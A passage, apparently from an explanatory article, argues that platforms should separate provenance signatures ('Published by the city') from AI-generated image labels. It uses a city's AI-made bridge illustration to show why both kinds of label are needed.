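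Doing both requires readers to understand two kinds of label, and the experiments described earlier suggest that many struggle with one. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned in comments on the March audit that inconsistent and incomplete labelling could affect online trust in unexpected ways. A platform could reduce the confusion by stating the claims separately in plain words, such as "Published by the city" on one line and "Picture made with AI" on another.

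Signing should come first as a defence against fake posts in the name of a known account, because an AI label doesn't show whether the account published anything. The city should still label its bridge illustration. Otherwise somebody will eventually share it as a photograph of a finished bridge, with the city's valid signature attached.
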